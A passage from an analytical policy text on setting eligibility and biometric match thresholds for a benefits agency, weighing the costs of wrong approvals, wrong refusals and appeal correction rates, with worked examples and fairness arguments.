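| Threshold 0.35, *r* = 10% | 150 | 50 | 45 | $723,000 |
| Threshold 0.64, *r* = 80% | 100 | 100 | 20 | $468,000 |

Fixing the appeal process saves $378,000 before the cost of the fixes, three times as much as moving the threshold. The new threshold helps only the 50 eligible people scored at 0.5. Better appeals can also help the 50 eligible people scored at 0.3 or 0.1. The agency couldn't approve that group automatically without also approving many more ineligible people. Even a partial fix that raised *r* from 10% to 33% would save as much as lowering the threshold.

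Lowering the threshold has advantages that the totals don't include. It takes effect at once, and the people it helps get their money on time. If the agency improves appeals instead, 80 eligible people must still go through one. An agency can also combine the two changes. If it could raise *r* only to 40%, the best threshold would be 0.44 and the total cost would be $642,000, which is less than it could achieve by changing the threshold alone.

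An easier appeal is easier for ineligible people too, and the basic formula assumes that refusing them costs nothing. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, give a general version that allows correct decisions to have costs. If *N* is the average cost of correctly refusing an ineligible person, the threshold becomes

(*A* − *N*) / (*A* − *N* + *C*).

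If 30% of refused ineligible people appeal, each appeal costs $400 to hear, and reviewers wrongly approve 10% of these appeals, then *N*, the expected cost of appeals per ineligible person refused, is 0.3 × (400 + 0.1 × 3,000) = $210. At an 80% correction rate, this lowers the threshold only from 0.64 to 0.62. Refusing 300 ineligible people would add $63,000 to the cost of the repaired system, but it would still clearly be the cheapest of the three policies.

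Accurate reviewers are as important as accessible ones, because careless reviewers could wipe out the gain from fixing the appeal route. If everyone the agency refused appealed, and reviewers reversed 30% of correct refusals, as Shavell's court did, *N* would be $1,300 and the ineligible appellants would cost $390,000, which is more than the whole gain. The threshold would fall to 0.50, because a refusal gives the agency little protection when so many ineligible people can overturn it.

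Applicants can also get help before a refusal. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, studied people who had a representative from the start of their claim for US disability benefits. Representation raised the chance of an award at the first decision and reduced appeals, but made no detectable difference to who eventually received benefits. Most of the people it helped would have won on appeal anyway, and they avoided the wait. NBER's *Legal Representation in Social Security Disability Insurance Claims* reports that early representation cut total processing time by 316 days and seems to deter some applicants from appealing. In the formula, early representation avoids *K* for people whose refusals would have been corrected, but there is no sign that it gets benefits for people who would otherwise never have received them.

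### What belongs in the costs

The most contestable figure is *L*. Someone who doesn't appeal may still have needed the money. In standard economic models, by contrast, people who leave a benefit when it becomes slightly harder to claim were already almost indifferent to claiming it, so they lose almost nothing.

*Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) shows how much depends on that assumption. It examines work requirements for adults without dependents who receive US food aid. The requirements reduced participation by 7% without raising employment, and the people who left were disproportionately poor. If we count only the paperwork burden on those who stayed, the requirements cost participants $1.27 for every dollar the government saved. The figure rises to $2.19 if we assume that some people left because they couldn't meet or document the requirement, and so lost a benefit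 they wanted. It rises to $3.58 if we also give the poorest participants twice the weight of everyone else.

Daniel's position resembles that of the people who couldn't comply. His *L* is the whole grant minus the small effort he saves by not claiming it, weighted for his poverty. A weight of two gives roughly the $6,000 in the example, but Cai and colleagues chose that weight to illustrate a preference for redistribution. They did not measure it, and it cannot be estimated from data. The $6,000 also leaves out further harm, such as an eviction.

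The agency must also decide whether withholding money from an eligible person counts as a saving. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the decision-maker's own position before the decision, to avoid mixing baselines. If the agency counts $3,000 paid to an ineligible person as a loss, it would seem consistent to count $3,000 withheld from Daniel as a gain, which would cut *L* to $3,000. A benefits agency has good reason to reject this, because the law entitles Daniel to the money and keeping it isn't a legitimate saving. A private lender has no duty to pay an applicant and would normally count the withheld money as a saving.

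Britain's Treasury advises analysts who use uncertain values of this kind to test a range of them. Its guidance, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), calls this sensitivity analysis. Keeping *A* at $3,000 and *K* at $600, the thresholds are:

| Correction rate (*r*) | *L* = $3,000 | *L* = $6,000 | *L* = $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

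At a correction rate of 50%, halving or doubling *L* moves the threshold between 0.62 and 0.32, about as far as it moves when *r* goes from 80% to 10%. Choosing *L* therefore deserves as much care as measuring *r*. In every cell of the table, an applicant scored at 0.75 should be approved and one scored at 0.2 refused, but the decision for an applicant scored at 0.5 depends on both *r* and *L*.

*K* needs the same scrutiny, because a late correction can do serious harm. The US Government Accountability Office's *Social Security Disability* (2020) found that most people who appealed a refusal of disability benefits waited more than a year for a final decision. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 people who appealed (1.3%) filed for bankruptcy while waiting, and between 2008 and 2019, 109,725 (1.2%) died before a decision. These figures include people who weren't eligible, and the wait didn't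 necessarily cause the bankruptcies or deaths. Even so, $600 looks low for a wait of more than a year. If *K* were $2,400, the threshold at an 80% correction rate would fall from 0.64 to 0.49, and the applicant at 0.5 would be approved. At a 10% correction rate, the threshold would barely change, because so few people get a correction.

The cost of a wrong approval, *A*, is also uncertain. *The Green Book 2026* tells analysts to exclude taxes and subsidies from market prices because they only move money between the government and everyone else. By that reasoning, a grant paid to the wrong person isn't lost to society, and *A* should be below $3,000. But the same guidance lists public-sector fraud and error as an effect to assess separately, and an agency with a fixed budget may have to turn away somebody else if it pays the wrong person.

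A wrong approval can also hurt the person who receives it. CBS News' *Social Security overpaid a woman by $35,000* describes how the US Social Security Administration told a woman to repay the money within 30 days or it would halve her benefits until it had recovered the debt. *Social Security billed her $11,681 for overpayments made when she was 13* (Arshad, 2026) reports on another woman's debt and on a bill in Congress that would stop the agency from collecting such debts from people who were children when they were overpaid.

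In Britain, an independent review of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, attributed widespread overpayments to systemic faults in how officials assessed earnings. The government is now re-examining more than 200,000 cases, and Carers UK (2026) says about 25,000 carers should have their debts adjusted. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025), carers don't need to request reassessment, so it can reach people who would never have appealed.

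Suppose Daniel's agency recovers $2,000 of every $3,000 it wrongly pays. If it counts only its own $1,000 loss as *A*, the threshold falls to 0.15 at a correction rate of 10%. If the recovery also does $2,500 of harm to the recipient, *A* is $3,500 and the threshold should be 0.39. People who struggle to appeal a refusal will probably also struggle to dispute a debt, so a lower threshold for people in Daniel's position could leave some of them owing money they have already spent on food. An agency that lowers its threshold should limit recovery from people who gave honest information, and count the money it forgoes as part of *A*.

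### When the score isn't a probability

In the formula, *p* must be a real probability. Vanderschueren and colleagues tested how much this matters on nine datasets covering fraud, marketing, lost customers and credit. They measured savings on a scale where 0 is no better than treating every case alike and 1 is perfect. An ordinary neural network scored 0.12 with the default threshold of 0.5, 0.35 with thresholds based on average costs, and 0.41 with thresholds calculated from the costs of each case.

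A network trained with extra weight on expensive mistakes did badly with the cost-based thresholds, scoring 0.13. The training had already shifted its outputs to reflect the costs, so applying the threshold counted them a second time. Recalibrating the outputs back into probabilities raised the score to 0.36. A team that reweights its training data to reflect the chance of correction can make the same error, and should either recalibrate the outputs or leave the threshold at 0.5.

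Language models pose a different problem if a team asks the same question several times and treats the share of "eligible" answers as a probability, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with chains of exceptions, where some people fail the standard test but qualify through an exemption. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, answered "ineligible" in all three runs for a 59-year-old veteran who qualified, so no threshold above zero would have approved the veteran. Newer models may get such cases right, but unanimous answers still show only that a model is consistent.

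Calibration can also go wrong if an agency checks its scores against its own past decisions. Daniel then counts as correctly refused, because nobody reversed his refusal, and a score of 0.3 may look accurate for a group in which half the people are eligible. At a correction rate of 10%, the agency would refuse that group when it should approve it, and lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't help. The random re-reviews that the agency uses to estimate *r* are a sounder basis for calibration, provided it also checks a sample of approvals.

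If the scores rank people well but aren't reliable as probabilities, the agency can skip the formula. It can try many thresholds on past cases whose true answers it knows, add up the costs for each and keep the threshold with the lowest total. Ling and Sheng note that this method only requires the scores to rank people accurately. In Probabl's fraud example, it raised the profit from €235,235 at the default threshold to €238,123. With perfect knowledge, the profit would have been €251,032. The agency still needs *A*, *K*, *L* and *r* to add up the costs.

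### Errors in *r*, and an *r* that moves

In the earlier example of 10,000 insurance denials, the appeal records were consistent with any *r* from 17% to 68%. At the grant's costs, that puts the threshold between 0.37 and 0.56. Re-reviewing 384 unappealed denials narrowed *r* to between 45% and 60%, and the threshold to between 0.46 and 0.52. This threshold range is narrow enough to settle the decision for most applicants.

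Because *C* changes linearly with *r*, an agency unsure of *r* can use its average estimate. It should worry more about overestimating *r* than underestimating it. If it assumes 80% when the true chance is 10%, it refuses the applicant at 0.5 and adds $1,230 to the expected cost, whereas the opposite mistake adds $660.

The relevant rate is also specific to eligible people who score near the threshold. The overall average includes people with very low scores, whose files probably look weaker to a reviewer and who may win appeals less often. An agency with enough re-reviews should estimate *r* separately for cases close to the cut-off.

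Changing the threshold can change *r*. NOSSCR's *110000 Americans died waiting for Social Security disability benefits in last decade* quotes the GAO's finding that median waits rose to 839 days for claims filed in 2015, after the recession had increased the number of claims. A stricter threshold could also lengthen waits by producing more appeals. Longer waits would raise *K* and lead more people to give up.

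Suppose the agency's appeals staff can correct only 40 wrong refusals for every 1,000 applicants. At a threshold of 0.64, there are 100 wrong refusals, so *r* is 40% and the formula gives a new threshold of 0.44. When the agency lowers its threshold to 0.44, wrong refusals fall to 50. The staff still correct 40 of them, so *r* rises to 80% and the formula gives 0.64 again. An agency that updated its threshold every year could alternate between the two thresholds indefinitely.

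The agency can avoid this by comparing the total cost of each policy, using the correction rate that the policy would produce. The stricter threshold costs $684,000 and the more lenient one $534,000, so the agency should stay at 0.44 rather than adopt the stricter threshold. But while the appeals staff are fully occupied, each additional wrong refusal either goes uncorrected or displaces one that would have been corrected. It therefore adds the full $6,000, whatever the average correction rate, so the right threshold is 0.33 until the backlog clears.

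## Match thresholds in identity checks

Ruth and Daniel's agency also has to check that the person collecting a payment is the person it approved. If it uses faces or fingerprints, that check has its own threshold. The score then measures how closely the face or fingerprint matches the approved person's, not eligibility, and a wrong approval can cost the genuine claimant as much as a wrong refusal.

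### From two images to a decision

The claimant says who they are, and the software compares a new image of them with a stored one, such as a passport photo. It turns each image into a template, a set of numbers describing the face or fingerprint, and scores how similar the two templates are. A score at or above the threshold counts as a match. In its teaching slides on biometrics, NIST describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy.

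The similarity score isn't the probability that the claimant is genuine. Suppose genuine claimants get a certain score 20 times as often as impostors do. In an office where one visitor in 10,000 is an impostor, about one person in 200,000 with that score is an impostor. On a website where half of all attempts are fraudulent, the figure is one in 21. An agency therefore can't enter a threshold from the cost formula directly into matching software. It must first convert the threshold into a score, using the software's error rates and an estimate of the share of attempts made by impostors.

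The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. NIST advises measuring it on pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Software can easily tell a young man from an old woman, so a test full of such pairs would make it look safer than it is. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that fall below the threshold.

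Some people never get a score because the camera can't find their face or the scanner can't read their fingertip, which is called a failure to capture. Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, points out that a highly accurate system can still be inaccessible to people who can't provide a usable sample or recover on their own after a failure. If 2% of genuine claimants fail at capture and 1% of the rest fail to match, the system turns away 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. Lowering the threshold until everyone with a usable sample matched would still exclude two-thirds of the people turned away.

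### Error rates and the US limits

The US guidelines of July 2025, by Temoshok and colleagues, limit one-to-one matching software to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100. Good software makes fewer errors. The software vendor Paravision reports in *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* that its algorithm wrongly rejected fewer than 0.65% of genuine pairs in every demographic group in NIST's June 2023 test, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. That test used existing photographs, so it leaves out people who never managed to take one. The guidelines require services to test their software in conditions similar to actual use and to publish the results.

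NIST reported in 2019 that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms varied with age, sex or racial background. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which presents results from its continuing tests, attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between faces, so they occur even with perfect photographs. A group that is under-represented in the training images may also get systematically higher or lower scores, which better photographs would not correct.

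Under the guidelines, no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. If 0.6% of genuine comparisons fail overall, no more than 0.75% may fail in any group. Checking this takes a large sample. A tester needs about 6,100 genuine comparisons from each group to measure a 1% failure rate to within a quarter of its value.

Temoshok and colleagues require a fixed threshold because, they say, changing it for each demographic group isn't feasible. This prevents an agency from evening out error rates by giving each group its own threshold. They weren't writing about appeals, but a fixed threshold also can't vary with a claimant's ability to appeal.

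Most wrong refusals may come from checking documents rather than matching faces. The same guidelines allow software that checks identity documents to reject up to 10% of genuine ones, ten times the limit for faces. A service that only just met both limits would turn away nearly 11% of genuine applicants at the first attempt, mostly because of their documents.

Some services compare a new applicant's face with everyone already enrolled, to catch people registering twice under different names. In this kind of check, a looser threshold causes more wrong refusals, because a false match stops a genuine applicant who resembles somebody else, such as a twin. The guidelines allow one false match per 1,000 searches, and a service may not decline anyone because of a match until a person has checked it.

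### Who bears a false match

When the agency approves an ineligible applicant, the money comes out of its own budget, but when an impostor collects Daniel's payment, Daniel goes without because the agency's records show that it has paid him. A looser match threshold on his account makes a wrong refusal less likely and a theft more likely, and either would harm him. He may not discover a theft for some time, and he has no phone or caseworker to help him report it.

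In the grant example, the monthly figures are $250 for the grant, $50 for a wrong refusal that the agency corrects, and $500 for one it doesn't. If the agency corrects 10% of wrong refusals, and a wrong approval costs only the $250 the agency pays out, the threshold is 35%.

But a theft costs $500 if Daniel never gets his money back. If he does, it costs $300, because the agency pays twice and he still bears the delay. If he gets it back 10% of the time, the average cost is $480, and the agency should pay only if it is at least 51% sure that the claimant is Daniel. For Ruth, who has a 90% chance of correcting either error, the required level rises from 72% to 77%. Counting theft narrows the gap between them from 37 points to 26.

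The right threshold depends heavily on who the impostors are. Suppose a strict threshold wrongly rejects 2% of genuine claimants at the first attempt and accepts one stranger in 100,000, while a loose one rejects 0.5% and accepts one stranger in 1,000. Suppose also that relatives who look like the claimant are accepted 100 times as often as strangers, and that each month 100,000 genuine claimants come to collect and impostors make 1,000 attempts.

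| Each month | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine claimants rejected at first | 2,000 | 500 |
| Still rejected, if retries work for 95% | 100 | 25 |
| Impostors accepted, if all are strangers | 0.01 | 1 |
| Impostors accepted, if all are similar-looking relatives | 1 | 100 |

The loose threshold is clearly better when the impostors are strangers, because it spares 75 people a lasting refusal and allows only about one more theft. It is worse when the impostors are relatives, because 99 more people lose their money. Fraudsters might also learn that people with little help face looser checks, and target their accounts.

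A strict match threshold does little to stop someone who holds up a good photograph of Daniel, because the photograph looks like him. Services need separate software to detect such tricks. Temoshok and colleagues require it to miss fewer than 7% of them in remote checks, a limit still far higher than 1 in 10,000. They also require services to send a notice after enrolling someone, with instructions for recipients who didn't enrol. The notice could alert Daniel to a theft if his post reaches him.

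### Random and persistent failure

Suppose 2% of checks fail each month. If the failures are random, a given person has about a 21.5% chance (1 − 0.98¹²) of failing at least once in a year, and most people who fail succeed when they try again. If the same 2% of people fail every month, they get nothing all year, while everyone else collects without trouble.

With 100,000 claimants, both patterns produce 24,000 failed checks a year. In the random case, about 21,500 people have an average of 1.1 failures each. In the persistent case, 2,000 people have 12 each, and each person loses $3,000 unless there is another way to collect. The monthly failure rate is the same in both cases, so an agency has to count failures per person to tell them apart.

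Real systems probably have some of both. If a share *s* of people always fail, and everyone else has a chance *q* of failing each attempt, the share still rejected after *m* attempts is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *s* at 0.5% and *q* at 1.5%, about 2% of people fail the first attempt, 0.52% fail twice and 0.50% fail three times. The rate levels off at *s*, so an agency can estimate the persistent share from the failure rate that remains when further attempts stop lowering it. It should include attempts made on different days, because several attempts in the same bad light are likely to fail together.

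Retries already correct nearly all random failures, so a looser threshold mainly saves people the trouble of trying again. Whether it helps with persistent failures depends on how close the person comes to matching. Someone whose stored photo is 15 years old may fall just short every time. A looser threshold would help, but so would a new photo, without making theft easier. A looser threshold would not help someone with no readable fingerprints, who needs a different kind of check.

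### After a failed check

An agency can offer five remedies, starting with the cheapest.

| Remedy | What it repairs | Added fraud risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Random failures | Impostors get more attempts too |
| Another biometric | Persistent failure of one trait, such as worn fingerprints | A second chance of a false match |
| Non-biometric route, such as a code sent by post | Failures to capture or match | Someone else may get hold of the code |
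| A person who vouches | Missing documents, and failures to capture or match | Collusion, or pressure on the person vouching |
| Staff override | Any of these failures, if staff have the authority | Bribery, deception and honest mistakes |

Having people retry first reserves the expensive remedies for those who need them. In the mixed example, retries reduce the number needing further help from about 2,000 per 100,000 to about 520. If a staff interview costs $150, the agency spends $78,000 on interviews instead of $300,000.

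Three attempts give an impostor up to three times the chance of a false match, so 1 in 10,000 becomes about 3 in 10,000. Accepting either a face or a fingerprint also raises the risk, to roughly the sum of the two false match rates. Collecting a second biometric also creates more data to protect. Biometric Update's *Digital ID presents challenges for some accessing public benefits online* reports advice to offer people several ways to prove their identity but to be cautious about biometrics, which are much harder to change than a password after a breach.

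The US guidelines allow some identity checks without biometrics. Temoshok and colleagues set three levels of assurance, and at the lower two a service can verify someone with a code sent to a confirmed postal address or phone number. A code sent by phone expires within 10 minutes, while one sent by post within the contiguous United States can last 21 days. These codes work for people whose faces or fingerprints the software can't read, but not for people without a stable address or phone. A relative in the same house could also open the envelope.

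Someone who knows the applicant can vouch for their identity when documents are missing, or confirm a circumstance such as homelessness. The service must first verify the voucher's identity to at least the level the applicant needs. It must also record the voucher's role and explain their possible legal liability. Daniel would therefore need to know somebody who could pass this check and would accept the possible liability.

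The guidelines call staff who handle exceptions "trusted referees". Services that use referees must train them to compare faces, inspect documents and notice signs of coercion, and review their skills every year. The services must also record why each case went to a referee and what the referee decided. An agency could use these records to estimate how often referees correct a failed check. This would have been impossible in Jharkhand, where dealers made exceptions informally.

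Services must document how they handle errors and exceptions. Temoshok and colleagues only recommend that services offer referees and let others vouch for applicants, though services must allow vouching for applicants under 18. A service could therefore follow the guidelines and still leave an adult who repeatedly fails the check with only its complaints procedure.

Exceptions can also attract fraud, because an impostor can fail the face check on purpose and ask for the easier route. The agency should therefore measure fraud on each route separately. A staff override is still probably a better remedy for Daniel than a looser match threshold. A member of staff sees the claimant and leaves a record, while a looser threshold makes theft easier at every check on Daniel's account. The override needs to be available on the spot, because Daniel may never get it if he has to phone or come back another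 day.

### Alternatives to biometrics in Britain

Britain's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) surveys certified identity services every year. *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) reports that OfDIA's October 2026 review found improved accessibility but remaining gaps in demographic testing, inclusive verification and alternatives to biometrics.

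The previous year's survey, OfDIA's *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2025* (2025), covers 47 live services, of which 94% used biometrics, mostly face recognition. Of the services using biometrics, 52% offered another route to people who didn't wish to use them. Biometric Update's *UK digital ID services show progress on inclusion but challenges still remain* reports a similar figure, nearly 50%, for the first survey. The question was about people who prefer to avoid biometrics, so some of those 52% may have had no route for people who try them and fail.

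Few services offered the other remedies. Only about five used more than one kind of biometric, and the only three that accepted vouching were businesses with fewer than ten employees. In its July 2026 market report, the UK government still listed vouching as an area for improvement. No service in the 2025 survey said it had skipped testing for bias, yet only 41% had accuracy figures for different demographic groups.

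OfDIA asked identity services why people failed to verify their identity. Of the services that collected this information, 60% listed missing identity evidence among the most common reasons, and 34% listed technology failure. These percentages count services rather than people, and the services range from a few users a month to over a million, so the figures don't show how many people fail for each reason. They do suggest that many people who fail in Britain need another form of evidence more than they need a different match threshold.

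## Arguments for and against treating people differently by their ability to appeal

Identity services that follow the US guidelines must use one fixed match threshold for everyone. An agency deciding who qualifies for a grant usually has more freedom, so it has to decide whether some applicants should face an easier test than others because of their ability to appeal.

### The case for different thresholds

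Given the grant's costs, a wrong refusal costs $1,140 on average when the applicant, like Ruth, has a 90% chance of getting it corrected, and $5,460 when the applicant, like Daniel, has a 10% chance. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that a single threshold assumes errors are equally costly for everyone, and that the case for it becomes more complicated when costs vary between people.

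Using a single threshold doesn't avoid the issue, because the threshold still depends on an average correction rate. If eight in ten applicants are placed like Ruth and two in ten like Daniel, the average is 74%, which gives a threshold of 0.60. That average is much higher than Daniel's chance of correction.

Many philosophers also hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, a view called prioritarianism. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that most statistical measures of fairness leave this out because they only compare groups with each other. But prioritarianism supports this proposal less than it first appears to, because people with weak recourse aren't always poor. A wealthy man with dementia and nobody to open his post, for example, has very weak recourse. The agency has also already allowed for Daniel's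 poverty by valuing the loss of a $3,000 grant at $6,000, so lowering his threshold again because he is poor would count his poverty twice.

### Same evidence, different answers

Ruth and Daniel have the same score, so approving one and refusing the other looks arbitrary. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), which discusses predictions of reoffending, calls equal treatment of equal scores individual fairness and notes that separate thresholds for separate groups violate it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) similarly found that, in decisions about detaining defendants, common statistical tests of fairness between racial groups conflict with holding every defendant to the same standard.

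Individual fairness alone doesn't make a model fair, since a model that refused everybody would satisfy it. Two people with the same score present the same evidence of eligibility, but a mistake may have very different consequences for each. Courts already adjust the standard of proof to the consequences of error, and demand stronger evidence for a criminal conviction than for an award of damages.

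That precedent supports only part of the proposal. Courts vary the standard of proof by type of case, but no court would convict a defendant on weaker evidence because she had a good appeal lawyer. By the same reasoning, an agency may lower its threshold for a kind of refusal that people find hard to appeal, but it shouldn't raise the threshold for Ruth because she has a caseworker.

Ruth also has a complaint that doesn't depend on comparing her with Daniel. If she qualifies, the law entitles her to the grant, and coping badly with paperwork isn't one of the conditions. A defender of the stricter test could answer that she will probably get her money eventually, while the savings could help somebody else. The strength of that answer depends partly on how much the agency would save.

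### Four policies compared

Suppose 10,000 people apply, with the same spread of scores as the earlier 1,000. Of these, 8,000 are placed like Ruth and 2,000 like Daniel. In 7,000 cases one bank statement would settle any dispute, and only 500 of these applicants are placed like Daniel. The other 3,000 cases depend on a record held by another office, and half of these applicants are placed like Daniel. The agency could choose among four policies:

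| Policy | Thresholds | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Never corrected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 0.60 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 260 | $5.00m |
| Weighting by case type | 0.67 for bank-statement cases, 0.48 for the rest | 1,150 | 850 | 185 | $4.96m |
| Individual weighting | 0.72 for people like Ruth, 0.35 for people like Daniel | 620 | 2,020 | 282 | $4.59m |
| One-sided weighting | 0.60 for people like Ruth, 0.35 for people like Daniel | 1,100 | 900 | 170 | $4.76m |

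Individual weighting has the lowest total cost, but it doubles the number of wrong refusals and leaves more of them uncorrected than a single threshold does. It eases the test for people like Daniel, which affects 200 applicants and saves $246,000 compared with the single threshold. It also tightens the test for people like Ruth, which affects 1,600 applicants and saves another $163,200, but the agency then refuses 1,120 more eligible people, 112 of whom never receive the grant.

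The second saving is also fragile. It is based on a cost of $600 for a corrected refusal, and it disappears if the true cost is above about $760. A few more weeks without money could easily raise it that far. The saving would also disappear if the extra appeals slowed the system down and the correction rate for people like Ruth fell from 90% to 88%. One-sided weighting gives up this saving but keeps the other, which is larger and more reliable.

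Ranking the policies by the gap between the two groups would reverse the order. Under a single threshold, 98% of eligible people placed like Ruth eventually get the grant, against 85% of those placed like Daniel. One-sided weighting narrows the gap to about 6 points, and individual weighting to 3.5. But people like Daniel do equally well under both kinds of weighting, so the gap is smaller under individual weighting only because people like Ruth do worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down, and object that it harms one group without helping the other. The objection would be weaker if the agency spent the savings on people like Daniel.

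They recommend "levelling up" instead, which means setting a minimum standard that every group must reach. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) writes this as *M*(*a*) > *t* for every group *a*, where *M* is whatever matters and *t* is the minimum. If *M* is the share of eligible people who eventually get the grant and *t* is 90%, the single threshold fails because of the 85% figure, and the other three policies pass. A minimum standard therefore requires the agency to do something for people like Daniel, but it doesn't settle which of the three policies to choose.

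Under one-sided weighting, a promise never to tighten the test means little without a starting point. An agency that already used a threshold of 0.80 could keep it for Ruth and truthfully say that it had tightened nothing. The starting point should be the threshold that the average correction rate justifies, which is 0.60 here. A fixed budget can also undermine the promise. Easing the test for people like Daniel adds 200 grants, or $600,000 a year, and the agency may recover that money by raising everybody's threshold later.

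### Feigning weak recourse

An easier test for people who can't appeal gives others a reason to pretend that they can't. Under one-sided weighting, a false claim changes the result only for people with scores between 0.35 and 0.60. In the example, these are the 800 applicants in Ruth's position with scores of 0.5. Half of them are ineligible, so each successful false claim costs $930 on average. The policy would remain better than a single threshold until about 265 of the 800 had lied successfully. If only ineligible people lied, though, 82 successful lies would cancel the gain. Individual weighting would also give the 1,600 people with scores of 0.7 a reason to lie.

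How many people lie depends on how the agency checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an organisation that chooses both a scoring rule and how often to check. Checks deter a lie when the expected penalty (the chance of detection times the loss if caught) is at least as large as the advantage of lying over the best honest option. In the paper's example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and would lose 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

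Checks sometimes accuse honest people, so more checking isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest when there is just enough checking to deter lies. They also find that an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsher penalties and fewer checks than is best for society. The threat of a harsh penalty, such as prosecution for misdescribing how much help he has, could stop Daniel from applying at all.

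Raising everyone's threshold to offset inflated scores would hurt the people least able to inflate theirs. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) gives an example in which no common threshold is right for both of two groups, because one can inflate its scores by up to 0.90 and the other by only 0.35. A common threshold of 0.90 keeps out everyone in the first group who shouldn't qualify, but people in the second group need a true score of at least 0.55 to reach it, when a true score of zero should be enough.

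An agency can avoid much of the problem by offering help that people who can easily appeal don't want. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) showed that aid in kind can deter impostors when the intended recipients value it more than impostors do. Daniel would value a phone call from someone who will fill in the appeal form much more than Ruth would, so few people would lie to get one.

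### An excuse to refuse more people

An agency that simply wants to spend less can also use the formula to justify a higher threshold. Suppose its managers assume that appeals correct 90% of wrong refusals for everyone, so they raise the common threshold from 0.60 to 0.72. The agency then refuses another 2,000 people, 1,400 of them eligible. If appeals actually correct 74% of wrong refusals, 364 of those eligible people never get the grant.

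Managers who prefer the kind of error that harms others can hide a skewed threshold by saying that publishing details would help people cheat. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg argue that an agency can publish its error rates for each group without helping anyone cheat. They would require the agency to justify a large imbalance between the two kinds of error.

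The same article suggests that treating everyone alike may already favour people like Ruth. A decision-maker who expects many complaints about refusals has a reason to approve more readily. Members of powerful groups complain and appeal when a system makes mistakes about them, so its designers have a reason to fix those mistakes. Groups with fewer resources to complain or appeal may go on getting worse decisions. Taking into account how likely each person is to get a mistake corrected would help offset this disadvantage.

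A rule against applying a stricter test to people because they can appeal removes most of an agency's incentive to overstate how well appeals work. An agency that wants to rely on a high correction rate should first have to measure it by re-reviewing a random sample of decisions, because the existence of an appeal form is very weak evidence that errors get corrected.

### Hurdles as a test of need

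Some economists would question the assumption that people who don't appeal need help. If appealing takes effort, perhaps the people who do it are those who need the money most. An agency that eased the test for everyone else would then be helping people who hardly want the grant.

Nichols and Zeckhauser gave the classic version of this argument. A government often can't observe how much a person needs a benefit, but it can demand something unpleasant in return, which they call an ordeal. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of welfare to one person and 10 to another. An ordeal that reduces a person's welfare by 11 units will deter the second person but not the first. This loss of welfare can be worthwhile if it lets the government give more to people in real need.

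The argument holds only if, as Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves state, the restriction burdens impostors substantially more than it burdens the intended recipients. An online appeal can do the reverse, since it burdens Daniel far more than Ruth even though he needs the money more.

Kleven and Kopczuk (2008), in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits*, defend hurdles on different grounds. In their model, forms and interviews are how a government finds out who qualifies. A person has true earning ability *a*, and qualifies if it is below a limit *ā*. The government sees only

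*ã* = *a* + *ε*/*α*,

where *ε* is random error with standard deviation *σ*, and *α* is how rigorous the test is. A more rigorous test is more accurate, but it also costs applicants more, so some eligible people stay away. Kleven and Kopczuk count these people as victims of error, just like those whom the government wrongly rejects. In their model, the best programme always involves a good deal of complexity unless it is universal.

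In the model, *σ* can also differ between equally eligible people, because of language barriers or unfamiliarity with official procedures. For example, two applicants might both be one unit below the limit, one with *σ* = 1 and the other, who speaks little English, with *σ* = 2. If the error follows a normal distribution, a single test approves the first with 84% probability and the second with 69%. Averaging four tests raises these figures to 98% and 84%, but both applicants have to take all four. Hurdles in this model therefore make decisions more accurate but also burden applicants, and a person who gives up may be as needy as one who continues.

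Evidence on who gives up comes from two American programmes. Deshpande and Li (*Who Is Screened Out?*, 2019) studied the closure of 118 Social Security field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of new recipients by 16%, or 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per postcode area each quarter. If the closures reduced awards only by discouraging applications, about four in five of the people who stayed away would have qualified.

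The office closures had the largest effects on people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Longer journeys explained only 4% of the fall in applications, while crowding at the remaining offices explained 54%. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar of benefit, but this depends on who deserves disability benefits. If only people with the most severe conditions do, the closures were worthwhile.

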